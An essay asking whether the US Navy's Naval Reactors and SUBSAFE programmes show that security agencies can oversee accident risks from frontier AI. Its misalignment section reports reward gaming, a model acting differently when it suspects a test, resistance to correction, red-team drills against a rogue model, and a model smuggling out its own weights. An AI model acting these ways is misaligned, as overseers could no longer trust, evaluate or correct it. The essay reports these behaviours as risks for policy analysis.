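# Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE: what two US Navy safety programmes show about national-security oversight of AI

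## The argument these two programmes are meant to answer

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy that is responsible for every nuclear reactor in the fleet, from design to disposal. SUBSAFE, the Navy's Submarine Safety Program, certifies that a submarine will stay watertight and can return to the surface if it floods. The Navy began SUBSAFE in 1963, after USS *Thresher* sank with all 129 people on board. Both programmes have such good accident records that other organisations with dangerous machinery have tried to copy them.

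Both also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Governments are deciding which agencies should oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and defence and intelligence bodies are obvious candidates. Critics of that choice argue that bodies that exist to counter enemies will neglect harms that no enemy causes (the neglect argument). Defenders answer by pointing to Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, two programmes inside the armed forces whose purpose is to prevent such harms.

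### Harm with and without an enemy

An accident hazard is harm that a system can do without any enemy acting, while an adversary hazard is harm that an intelligent opponent causes by theft, sabotage or attack. Older writing calls safety work on accident hazards "non-adversarial".

*Thresher* was lost to an accident hazard. Investigators blamed a joint in the salt-water piping, according to *Recognizing SUBSAFE Excellence* (Scott, 2022). The joint relied heavily on silver brazing, in which molten filler metal bonds two pipes without melting the pipes themselves. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, faced an adversary hazard. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined the project's security. The two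 hazards call for different defences because an engineer can test a thousand joints to learn how often they fail, while a spy will change behaviour in response to the tests.

Some events combine an enemy attack with an accidental failure. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a case from 1991. A timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an incoming Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran.

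Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, is the case that matters for AI. It is an accident hazard by origin. CNAS stresses that it can arise in training with no adversary involved, and describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In another such experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of an obstacle course because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. It still ran right after the experimenters moved the coin.

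Unlike a bad pipe joint, a misaligned AI system may behave better while it is being inspected. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of awareness that it might be under test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. A misaligned system may also resist correction. CNAS therefore recommends exercises, similar to counter-intelligence drills, in which a team plays a model that has turned against its operators, with access to email or code, and looks for ways past the safeguards.

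Google DeepMind's strategy paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risk into four areas instead of two: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from many parties interacting. It treats severe harm from plain mistakes as much less likely than harm from misalignment. It also allows for mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. "Accident" here therefore means only that no human enemy started the harm, and does not imply a slip.

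The more a misaligned system resembles a hostile insider, the less reason there is to expect security bodies to ignore it, and the less useful a programme for pipes and reactors is as a model. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE are most relevant to the part of the problem that looks like ordinary engineering failure.

### Why a security body might neglect accidents

The strongest form of the neglect argument is about incentives and does not assume that officers are callous. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), by a law professor, gives the best general statement of the mechanism. It argues that federal agencies with several goals underperform on those that interfere with what they see as their main job and that outsiders cannot easily measure. Its main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of conservation.

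Accident prevention in a security agency fits both conditions. The agency's main job is to counter an opponent, and the results, such as deployed weapons and captured spies, are visible. Careful testing delays the weapons, and its benefit is an accident that never happens, so for years nobody can tell a safe programme from a lucky one. Biber doubts that agencies can usually fix this measurement problem themselves, because of inertia and because they have to recruit and keep staff who are committed to the mission. People join a security agency to defeat opponents, and the agency probably promotes those who succeed.

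Institutions can also focus on the wrong danger for decades. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, argued that forty years of Cold War had shaped American institutions around missile attack by a hostile state. He notes that in the months before the attacks of September 2001, the president's national security leadership met formally almost 100 times and discussed terrorism at two of those meetings. This example shows security bodies missing an unfamiliar enemy, and applying it to accidents extends Perrow's argument. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, reports a still broader claim by the scholar Nathan Sears that governments failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because they framed them as matters of national security rather than of humanity's survival. That claim concerns the grand strategy of states, so it is hard to use it to predict how any one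 safety office will behave.

The Coast Guard is a closer example of a security mission crowding out work on accident hazards, or at least putting pressure on it. Besides guarding the coast, it regulates for safety and the environment, and after 2001 the government moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security. Cuellar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, described a bureau whose regulatory work was under pressure from new missions, shifting budgets and the reorganisation itself. A bipartisan group of legislators had predicted this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

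Secrecy makes all of this worse. If a goal suffers when outsiders cannot measure it, classification threatens nearly every goal by making it harder to measure, and an agency may hide even its accidents. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control of atomic energy, on how secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation.

The critics can also point to the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued in January 2026. The strategy, signed by the secretary, instructs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and it sets up a monthly board with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute. Funding will depend mainly on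 measures of usage and mission impact, which is almost exactly the arrangement Biber warns about. Secretary Pete Hegseth said, in remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

The strategy governs how the military adopts AI, but a body that oversees AI developers might behave differently. The strategy also doesn't define "alignment". CNAS points out that the department's AI lexicon uses the word for how well a model represents human preferences or values, which is looser than the sense that concerns safety researchers. Still, an instruction to tolerate imperfect alignment for the sake of speed seems like a bad sign for accident prevention.

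The same worry arose when the UK's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It compared this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. The paper is an advocacy group's interpretation of the rebrand, and it concedes that the change may be only in name.

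### The reply, and how far it reaches

The two naval programmes are offered as evidence against this argument. *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, proposes a naval AI organisation modelled on Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover created. Its main evidence is that Naval Reactors had accumulated over 6,200 reactor-years of operation "without a single radiological incident". A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and the total has grown since. The corresponding claim for SUBSAFE is that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine. It comes from *USS Thresher* (2023), an article by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs the programme and has an interest in presenting it favourably.

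The American military's concern with accidents also shows in its general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, which sets thresholds for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is otherwise hostile to military influence on AI safety, quotes the standard's aim of "eliminating hazards, where possible", and adds that such standards can set precedents for civilian systems. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) offers a theoretical reply. In its formal model, competing missions do hurt an agency's performance, but splitting them up can be worse when the underlying tasks need coordination. A reactor seems to be such a case, since the same people know how to run it hard and how it breaks.

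Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE don't refute the neglect argument as careful critics usually make it. Biber's claim, for example, is about a systematic tendency, which can have exceptions. Either programme alone would refute the claim that security bodies never look after accident hazards, but hardly any careful critic says that.

To get from two successes to a claim about what usually happens, one has to ask how the successes came to anyone's attention. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose there are fifty defence safety programmes. A pessimist thinks each had a 10 per cent chance of turning out well, and an optimist thinks 90 per cent. Pick two at random and find both in good order: the pessimist gave that a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the optimist 81 per cent, so the finding favours the optimist by 81 to 1. Now suppose instead that somebody searches all fifty and brings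 back two good ones. The pessimist expected at least two to exist with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.97

and the optimist was practically certain of it. The same two programmes now favour the optimist by about 1.03 to 1, which is next to nothing. People cite Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE *because* they succeeded, so the real situation is much closer to the search than to the random draw. Hatz finds related worries in the literature on nuclear analogies, where Zaidi and Dafoe raise the problem of having a single case and a possibly biased historical record.

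It is also unclear whether the defence setting caused the programmes' success. It may have done so by providing ample money and the power to give orders. Or the programmes may have succeeded in spite of it, because particular people fought for them or because a reactor accident or a flooded hull would wreck the mission along with the crew. If safety was essential to the mission, it was never a secondary goal in Biber's sense, and the theory did not predict neglect. The programmes' own histories are not enough to decide between these explanations. Comparing the two programmes with other defence programmes, which shared the setting but perhaps not the results, can help, as can comparing them with civilian organisations that borrowed the methods without the setting. The first question, though, is whether the two programmes' records, including their lapses, are as good as their admirers believe.

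Even if the answers turn out to be mixed, the cases would still be useful, because we could ask which of the conditions behind an exception to a tendency also hold for frontier AI. Hatz similarly argues that nuclear analogies in general can teach us something useful even when they show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Reactors, depth and ballast

A naval reactor supplies heat to a steam engine. The US fleet uses pressurised-water reactors, in which uranium atoms split in the core and heat the water around them. High pressure keeps that water liquid far above its normal boiling point. Pumps push it through tubes in a steam generator, where its heat passes through the tube walls and boils a separate supply of water at lower pressure. The steam spins turbines that turn the propeller and make electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generator. The two circuits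 do not mix, so the radioactive water stays in the first. None of this needs air, so a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. Inserting the control rods stops the splitting of atoms within seconds, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and go on releasing energy, known as decay heat. Just after shutdown, decay heat is six or seven per cent of the power at which the reactor was running, or about ten megawatts for a reactor that had been producing 150 megawatts of heat. A few hours later it is roughly one per cent. If cooling fails, decay heat can be enough to melt the fuel, so a shut-down reactor still needs a competent crew.

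The other danger is depth, because sea pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres. Test depth is the deepest a submarine may go in normal peacetime operation and trials. Crush depth, further down, is where the hull collapses. A submarine dives by letting seawater into ballast tanks outside its pressure hull. To surface in an emergency, the crew "blow" the tanks by releasing compressed air into them from storage bottles, which drives the water out through openings in the bottom and makes the boat lighter than the water it displaces. The deeper the boat, the less water a given bottle of air can push out. At 300 metres the air takes up about a thirtieth of the space it would fill at the surface, and any flooding adds weight while the crew blow the tanks. The other way up is to angle the bow upward and drive to the surface, which requires power from the reactor.

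On 10 April 1963 *Thresher* was making a deep dive in stages, stopping every 100 feet to check its systems, while the rescue ship *Skylark* listened from the surface. Near test depth, *Skylark* received part of a message, which NAVSEA quotes: "Have positive up-angle. Attempting to blow". The bow was angled upward, and the crew were trying to empty the ballast tanks.

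## Naval Reactors: one office responsible for every naval reactor

The reactor that *Thresher* needed to drive to the surface, like every other in the fleet, was the responsibility of an office that Hyman Rickover had run for fifteen years. Rickover had spent the first two decades of his naval career as an electrical engineer. In 1946 the Navy sent him for a year to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a Manhattan Project site, and he came away convinced that a reactor could soon drive a submarine. Many of the people whose support he needed disagreed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the nation's nuclear work after the war, resisted the idea. Yang writes in *Rickover's Lessons* that even Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had doubts early on.

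### Two employers

Rickover got round the resistance by working for both organisations. The office he founded in 1948 belonged to both the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the AEC, and he headed it in both. If the AEC refused him something, he could answer that it was a priority for the Navy, and he could use the AEC against the Navy in the same way. The AEC had the laboratories and the reactor fuel, while the Navy had the ships and the crews, so an official in either who wanted to cut the project or lower its standards had to deal with the other organisation. Rickover seems to have devised this arrangement to build submarines sooner. It also protects engineering standards from superiors in a hurry, which is important but apparently a by-product.

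Rickover had practical reasons for wanting so much control. Zirconium, the metal he needed for cladding the fuel, withstands heat and lets neutrons through, but by 1949 the whole world had purified only about enough to fill a shoebox. Another division of the AEC had contracted out production, but the companies could not scale it up. After a year's delay, Rickover got permission for Westinghouse to make the metal at Bettis, the laboratory near Pittsburgh that it ran for the AEC, while the federal Bureau of Mines worked on purification. He invited commercial bids only after capacity had risen to thousands of tons. According to Yang, Westinghouse said "Rickover made us do it" when the Secretary of the Navy asked how it had managed the increase.

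Trained people were scarce too. Rickover required each officer and engineer he hired to submit a self-study plan in physics, chemistry and metallurgy, totalling 854 hours, or about 16 hours a week for a year. He also worked with Oak Ridge on a one-year school that soon produced about 100 graduates a year. *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, went to sea in January 1955. By 1962 the Navy was operating 27 nuclear submarines and three nuclear surface ships, according to *Nuclear Navy*, the AEC's history of the programme (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974).

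Rickover posted engineers from his own office to live near the contractors' plants and report problems straight to him, whereas most government customers left their contractors alone and administered the paperwork. He told one of these engineers, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs", because he worried that they would come to see things as the contractor did.

### What the law fixed

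The arrangement depended heavily on Rickover for as long as he stayed. Meanwhile, in 1974, Congress abolished the AEC, partly because one agency was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors. The naval office stayed with the development work, which moved to the Department of Energy in 1977.

Rickover retired in 1982 after almost 34 years as director. On 1 February of that year, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, whose stated purpose included "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program". The order, printed in full in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires one person to head both the Navy's unit and the Energy Department's. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or an active or retired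 naval officer. The President must approve the choice. An officer who takes the post is nominated for four-star admiral. The term is eight years, which NASA (2003) called the longest chartered tenure in the military. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy may end it early or extend it only if both agree.

The director supervises the laboratories and is responsible for every plant from research through design, construction, testing, refuelling and repair to disposal. He has a say in choosing, training and assigning the people who run the plants. He also sets and enforces the standards for reactor safety and for radiation, covering workers and the public. The order therefore kept one official in charge of both building and regulating the Navy's reactors, eight years after Congress had separated those roles in civilian nuclear power.

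The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, but can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, said in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the director's rank and long term provide continuity and stature.

A later president can revoke an executive order, so in 1984 Congress enacted that this one "shall remain in force until changed by law". Congress protected the order again in 1999, when it set up the National Nuclear Security Administration inside the Energy Department to run the nuclear weapons complex. The director became a deputy administrator of the new body and reports to the Secretary through its head. But the section of the U.S. Code that lists the head's powers, *Administrator for Nuclear Security*, leaves out the functions of Naval Reactors, so the head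 has no authority over the director's work.

These provisions make a director hard to pressure and also hard to remove. They would protect a careless director as well as a careful one, so they cannot explain the safety record by themselves.

### Rules of work

In 1979 Rickover wrote down his principles for the first issue of a magazine for federal managers. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints the article. Rickover told his readers that nobody could learn management from an article. His nine headings are ownership, responsibility, attention to detail, priorities, knowing what is going on, hard work, checking up, formality and facing the facts.

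Some of these are general advice, but others are more specific. Rickover used "ownership" to mean that people should do a job as if they were going to hold it indefinitely, since someone who is already looking for the next post will not care what happens in ten years. He held that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible", and that when something goes wrong it must be possible to name the person who answers for it. He also wanted an independent source to check his own work, and he wanted actions put in writing so that an engineer could find out years later why somebody had made a decision.

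NASA's 2003 report is the fullest public account of how the office turned these principles into routine. It came out of the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, which the two organisations began in August 2002 to compare their safety practices. The NASA team held a few meetings with Naval Reactors and sat in on a training session, and Storm Kauffman, the office's director of reactor safety, signed to verify the description. The report is a reliable guide to how the office means to work, but weaker evidence of how its staff behave when something goes wrong.

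**Margins in the design.** Bowman had a maxim for his engineers: "Expect the worst to happen." They build the plant to regulate itself. In a pressurised-water reactor the cooling water also slows down the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones. If the water gets hotter it expands and slows fewer of them, and the power falls before anyone touches a control. The designers duplicate important pumps and valves, strengthen the plant against battle shock, and leave the crew time to respond when something breaks. Different groups then analyse the safety of the same plant separately, working through accidents in which the core makes too much power or gets too little cooling. One laboratory leads on a new design while the other reviews it. (The second is Knolls, near Schenectady in New York.)

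The designers avoid changing the previous plant's design unless the benefit is clear. Naval Reactors allows only alarms that call for a response from an operator, and the crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they cannot clear. By contrast, at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off as it began.

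NASA's team noticed that Naval Reactors writes fewer requirements than NASA did, chooses ones that engineers can meet, and enforces them almost without exception. NASA tended to set requirements as goals, knowing that projects would miss many of them, and its programme managers signed a waiver for each miss. When waivers are that common, a new one no longer warns anyone of a problem.

In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 staff at headquarters, some 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices. Three senior staff members and then the director, an admiral, interview each engineer who applies to headquarters. Those hired commit to five years and spend six months at a reactor school at Bettis. The best may stay longer, and many of the senior staff have spent their careers there. Even the head of public communications has technical training. The director also interviews every officer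 who applies to operate reactors in the fleet, and makes the final decision. Operators train for more than a year before they qualify, and must requalify every two years.

**Residents.** Rickover posted engineers to his contractors, and those postings have become permanent field offices, with about 70 people at each laboratory and 6 to 20 at each shipyard. Senior people from headquarters run the offices and often return to top jobs there. At the shipyards, staff turn up unannounced on any of the three daily shifts and can stop an operation they think is unsafe. For lesser faults at the laboratories, they file a report, and the manager has a week to say what he will do about it. The heads of the field offices and of the main contractors each talk privately with the admiral at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships write to him every quarter. If one of them would prefer to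 keep a problem quiet, the admiral is therefore likely to hear about it from someone else.

Naval Reactors teaches future captains to take small problems seriously. One instructor talks to them about megacuries of radioactivity, then another talks about picocuries, a unit smaller by a factor of 10¹⁸. The lesson is that people who worry about picocuries will not have to deal with megacuries. Ships and sites must report any departure from normal operation, including faults in training and administration. For the most serious grade, an "incident", the captain must write directly to the director. The ship proposes how to prevent a repetition, headquarters engineers judge whether the proposal would work, and other ships and sites get the report so they can check for the same fault.

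Nine land-based prototype reactors generated 12,000 such reports over their history. In 1991 Congress's audit arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), read more than 1,700 of them and found mostly trivial matters such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes.

These reports bear on the measurement problem in Biber's version of the neglect argument. Naval Reactors counts the small faults that might lead to an accident, and there are thousands of them, so the agency seems to have solved the problem itself, at least for its own purposes. But the counts depend on people reporting faults honestly. The office doesn't assign blame in its fact-finding meetings, but it also holds each person accountable for safety and sends the worst news to an admiral who controls careers. People who fear being held accountable more than they trust the meetings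 to be blame-free have a reason to hide problems, and the cheating and falsified logs in the fleet show that some did.

**Examination of crews.** Before a new reactor starts up for the first time, a team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director personally authorises the start. He also supervises the first sea trials. Once a year the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, four to seven people including one or two former captains, spends two or three days on each ship. The board gives the whole engineering department a written examination, reads its records, interviews some of its members and watches them handle simulated emergencies. It reports to the ship's chain of command and to Naval Reactors at the same time. The engineers who wrote a requirement also join audits of shipyards and laboratories, where they see whether people can follow it.

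**Dissent.** Bowman told the NASA team that he felt uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. When nobody objects, managers have a duty to look for objections. Since 1996 the office has taught this through a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its rocket boosters. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. More than 5,000 people in the naval programme had taken the seminar by May 2003, when 15 senior NASA managers attended its 143rd presentation.

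### One change to a procedure

An invented example shows how these habits fit together in a single decision. Suppose a crew finds that a step in the procedure for restarting a coolant pump does not suit the pump's condition. The crew may not improvise, because Bowman's rule is that people follow the procedure or stop work while engineers revise it. The problem goes to one of the laboratories, where an engineer drafts a change.

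The laboratory must reach its own view without first checking what answer headquarters would like. Specialists from each relevant field review the draft recommendation. If one of them disagrees, the author must state the objection in the recommendation and explain why the laboratory did not adopt it. When reactor safety is at stake, the author must also discuss the objection with the laboratory's general manager. The laboratory then sends the recommendation as a letter, with copies to the other main contractor. Nobody may take an official action by email.

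At headquarters the letter goes to the "cognizant engineer", who is responsible for that piece of equipment. The engineer circulates the recommendation for comment, asks the laboratory questions, decides whether to approve it, and writes the reply. The reply then circulates inside the office as what the staff call a "tissue". The engineer lists who must concur and who only gets a copy, but anyone on the copy list can say that another specialist should be involved. For the pump, the list would probably include the people responsible for pumps, fluid systems, reactor safety and the ships concerned. It would also include serving fleet operators on shore duty, since the change affects what operators do.

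A pink copy goes to the admiral at the same time. Rickover took the pinks home every night, drafts included. When his officers protested that they could not keep up with all that paper themselves, he told them to make sure he did not know more about their work than they did. The pinks still went to the director under Bowman. If the director questions a letter, it is held until the author, usually with the section head, has satisfied him.

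Each reviewer must be satisfied that the change is sound in his own field and that it is a good idea overall. The author and reviewers try to settle any disagreement themselves, and if they fail, their section heads try. If that also fails, the objector writes a dissent and both sides take the dispute to the admiral, who decides or orders more work. If the reply changes substantially during review, the author must go back to everyone who has already concurred or start again with a new tissue and pink. The office may also send the new procedure to a ship for a trial under controlled conditions. Headquarters still expects the laboratory or shipyard that receives the reply to object if it sees a technical mistake.

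Although a dozen people may sign one letter, the office considers this consistent with Rickover's dislike of shared responsibility. In its view, each signer becomes responsible for the change, and the author remains fully responsible too. Urgent equipment faults follow a quicker route that still requires every review and a written record.

The director of Naval Reactors makes the final decision in safety disputes and is also responsible for producing the Navy's reactors. In most organisations, the engineers with technical authority are independent of the people who answer for cost and schedule. NASA's report treats the combined role as a strength. Because the office manages its own reactor work, no outside programme manager can press it to skip a test. The director must still weigh safety against delivery himself, but his engineers can force him to hear the objections first.

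### Safety without a safety office

NASA's best-known finding about Naval Reactors was that safety and quality had become so much a part of everyone's work that "a quality or safety office per se is unnecessary". The reasoning is close to Rickover's. If a separate office is responsible for safety, engineers may treat safety as that office's problem and wait to be told what is wrong with their work. The general manager at Knolls similarly cautioned his staff that outside reviews did not lessen their own responsibility.

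Naval Reactors has a Reactor Safety and Analysis section, one of about 25 sections that report to the director. Its head has no equipment or project of his own, so he is fairly free of cost pressure. The section reviews changes that affect safety, does the analyses meant to show that a design protects the public, and tracks problems at civilian plants. It has no veto, and its disputes with other sections go up to the director like any others. The laboratories have independent safety committees that comment on proposals but can't block them. The office therefore does a good deal of independent checking, but nobody in it can hand responsibility for safety over to the checkers.

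The arrangement also depends on conditions that most organisations lack. Everyone in authority can follow the technical argument. The office does one kind of work and has three main contractors and 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which it has worked with for decades. NASA observed that naval reactors are designed so that a fault is unlikely to lead quickly to major damage, whereas the crew of a shuttle or a submarine may have very little time to respond. By 2003 the office could base its requirements on 5,400 reactor-years of experience, far more operating time than the shuttle had accumulated.

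Naval Reactors' structure explains less of its safety record than one might expect. NASA's team noted that Naval Reactors was in some ways more like the space shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, because the shuttle programme also settled technical disputes within its own line of command. The shuttle programme had more separate safety offices and outside review panels than Naval Reactors, yet it had just lost *Columbia* and its crew of seven. NASA's team did not conclude that the agency should copy Naval Reactors' structure, and instead recommended stronger independent safety bodies.

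### Who checks Naval Reactors

Civilian power stations need a licence from the NRC, which can refuse it or shut a plant down, but naval reactors do not. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, has no jurisdiction over naval reactors either, because its statute excludes activities under Executive Order 12344. According to NASA's report, external assessment of the safety of naval plants is "limited to reviews by the NRC" and the committee of experts that advises it.

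In these reviews, the NRC's staff and its advisers examine each new class of reactor design and read the classified safety analyses. They compare particular features with the best commercial practice, as they did in 2002 for the *Virginia* class of submarines. Their advice does not bind the director as a licence condition would bind a power company, and they do not inspect the plants at sea. The office accepts the reviews as a matter of policy.

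The Safety Board played an even smaller part. In a September 2003 letter, its chairman, Conway (2003), thanked Bowman for a set of annual reports on radioactive waste, worker safety and radiation exposure. He praised a "model program" and called several of its traits "worthy of emulation", including achievable requirements and thorough audits. The letter came from knowledgeable people who had read the office's own reports, not from an inspection, and some of the Board's members and staff had once worked for Naval Reactors.

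The GAO went much further, spending 14 months in the early 1990s on environmental, health and safety practices at the laboratories and prototype sites, with free access to people and records. It reviewed 919 audits by the field offices over three years, 28 by headquarters, and 199 reports of radiological deficiencies from one laboratory in a single month. Nearly all the problems were minor, and the GAO took their number as a sign that the auditors were thorough. It told a House panel that it had "found no significant deficiencies". This is the best outside evidence about the office's methods, because Congress can send the GAO without the director's consent. However, it mostly concerns sites on land rather than the ships.

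*United States Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a set of slides that Naval Reactors showed in 2003, lists other favourable verdicts. In a 2001 report, the GAO credited the office with "strong internal controls". In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a radiological survey of the office's site at Windsor, Connecticut, and called the survey report a "standard for the future". An organisation naturally picks its best reviews for such a list, but environmental law provides some checks that the office has not arranged for itself. State and federal regulators can audit its compliance in areas that the law has not assigned to Naval Reactors, and the office must publish environmental impact statements for some projects.

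Congress controls the office's funding and could change the law, but it has mostly protected the office, twice writing the executive order into statute. The same slides list "Congressional support in DOE realignment" (DOE is the Energy Department) among the office's recent dealings with outsiders. Rickover and his successors also gave long testimony to committees, including after Three Mile Island and after *Columbia*, but on those occasions the committees wanted to learn from Naval Reactors, not investigate it.

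The outside reviewers can examine a new design, a laboratory or a survey of contaminated ground, and their findings have generally been favourable. But the director decides whether a particular naval reactor is safe enough to run, and none of the outside reviewers routinely makes that decision.

### Secrecy, cost and Rickover himself

Most of the office's technical requirements are classified, and so are its safety analyses. An independent engineer therefore cannot check whether the margins are as wide as the office claims. Critics of security agencies object to this kind of secrecy. The office replies that it has published annual reports since 1965 and that reviewers with clearances have seen the rest. For *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, Duncan (1990) also had free access to files and staff from 1974 until Rickover retired. But he was a government historian with a desk in the admiral's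 office, and the Energy Department commissioned the book.

The reply is stronger for some hazards than for others. Workers receive small doses of radiation every day, so published figures over many years are a fair test of how well the office controls them. A core meltdown would be rare even in a mediocre programme, so the absence of one gives outsiders much less evidence of how well the office prevents them. On that risk, the public has to trust the classified analyses and the few people who have read them.

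Critics of the programme's cost complain that nobody has much reason to economise. The laboratories serve no other customer and employ about 5,500 people. Many suppliers sell a large share of their output to the nuclear Navy. The main contractors receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early or cheaply, which removes a temptation to cut corners but also a reason to save money. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the Navy from 1970 to 1974, wanted larger numbers of cheaper, conventionally powered ships and fought Rickover over it.

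Defenders point out that Rickover built *Nautilus* without cost overruns, as Yang reports, and that the White House budget office rated the programme "effective" in its 2002 report on the 2003 budget. They could add that a submarine tied up for repairs is expensive too. These points don't show whether the margins are wider than they need to be, and secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to judge.

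The last complaint is about Rickover's power. He seated candidates for his programme on a chair with shortened front legs and stood over them while he questioned them. He told one applicant who liked hiking to bring proof by the next morning that he had climbed Goat Mountain, a structure in a zoo's goat enclosure. The applicant climbed it, had a tourist take his picture and got the job. *Against the Tide*, by the retired rear admiral Oliver, describes how Rickover had to push aside the diesel submarine officers, who had a large share of the credit for winning the Pacific war. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme, and this is hard to reconcile with the advice about dogs.

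His admirers answer that high standards make enemies and that the office has outlived him. The second point is stronger. By 2003 the office had run for two decades under directors with fixed terms, and NASA's team found the tissues, the pinks and the interviews still in use. The office therefore did not work only because of the force of Rickover's personality.

The law, however, secures only part of this. The executive order sets the director's post, rank, term and powers, but it does not mention concurrence, written dissent or any duty to look for disagreement. Rickover taught those habits and later directors chose to keep them, so a future director would be free to drop them.

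## The loss of USS Thresher and the SUBSAFE certificate

The Navy keeps SUBSAFE's rules in a manual that applies to everyone who designs, builds or repairs a submarine, so the programme depends less than Naval Reactors does on the habits of whoever is in charge. The Navy wrote most of the rules in response to what investigators learned about *Thresher*.

### The last dive

*Thresher* was a fast, quiet, deep-diving submarine, the first of her class. When she sailed in April 1963, she had just come out of a shipyard and carried 17 civilian technicians along with her 112 officers and sailors.

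While Thresher was in the yard, inspectors used ultrasonic testing, then a new technique, on some of the silver-brazed joints in her pipes. About 3,000 of the joints had to withstand full sea pressure. The yard allowed the tests only if they did not delay the ship, and inspectors tested 145 joints. They found 14 per cent of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. This is the Navy's account, from Sullivan (2003), *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, testimony to Congress by the head of the office that sets SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

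That extrapolation is rough. Fourteen per cent of 145 is about 20 joints. If the inspectors had picked the 145 at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 9 to 20 per cent, or from 270 to 610 joints out of 3,000. But they may have tested whichever joints they could reach in the time, and those could have been better or worse than the others. A substandard joint also might not fail. Still, even 270 doubtful joints were a good reason to keep a submarine from diving to her limit, and the Navy allowed the dive.

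Sullivan told Congress what the Navy thinks happened next. One or more joints failed, and seawater flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. The safety engineer Leveson explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that *Thresher* had no central controls for the valves that isolated her seawater pipes. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but air cools sharply as it expands out of a storage bottle. Moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes, so too little air reached the tanks to offset the weight of the incoming water.

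The Navy's court of inquiry tested parts of this account by experiment. Captain Martin, who piloted the bathyscaphe *Trieste* during the search for the wreck, published excerpts from the court's report with his own comments. When engineers tested the air system of a sister ship, *Tinosa*, on the surface, ice stopped the flow within 30 seconds. They also directed a jet of water at test-depth pressure onto a piece of electronic equipment, which produced spray, fog and a great deal of noise.

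The court estimated that the hole was between two and five inches across. For a sense of scale, take 300 metres of water above such a hole. The water enters at

√(2 × 9.8 × 300) ≈ 77 metres per second

and the jet fills only about 60 per cent of the opening. A two-inch hole would then let in about 6 tonnes a minute, and a five-inch hole about 35. According to the Navy's underwater listening network, *Thresher* passed crush depth about six minutes after her reactor shut down.

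### Which failure came first

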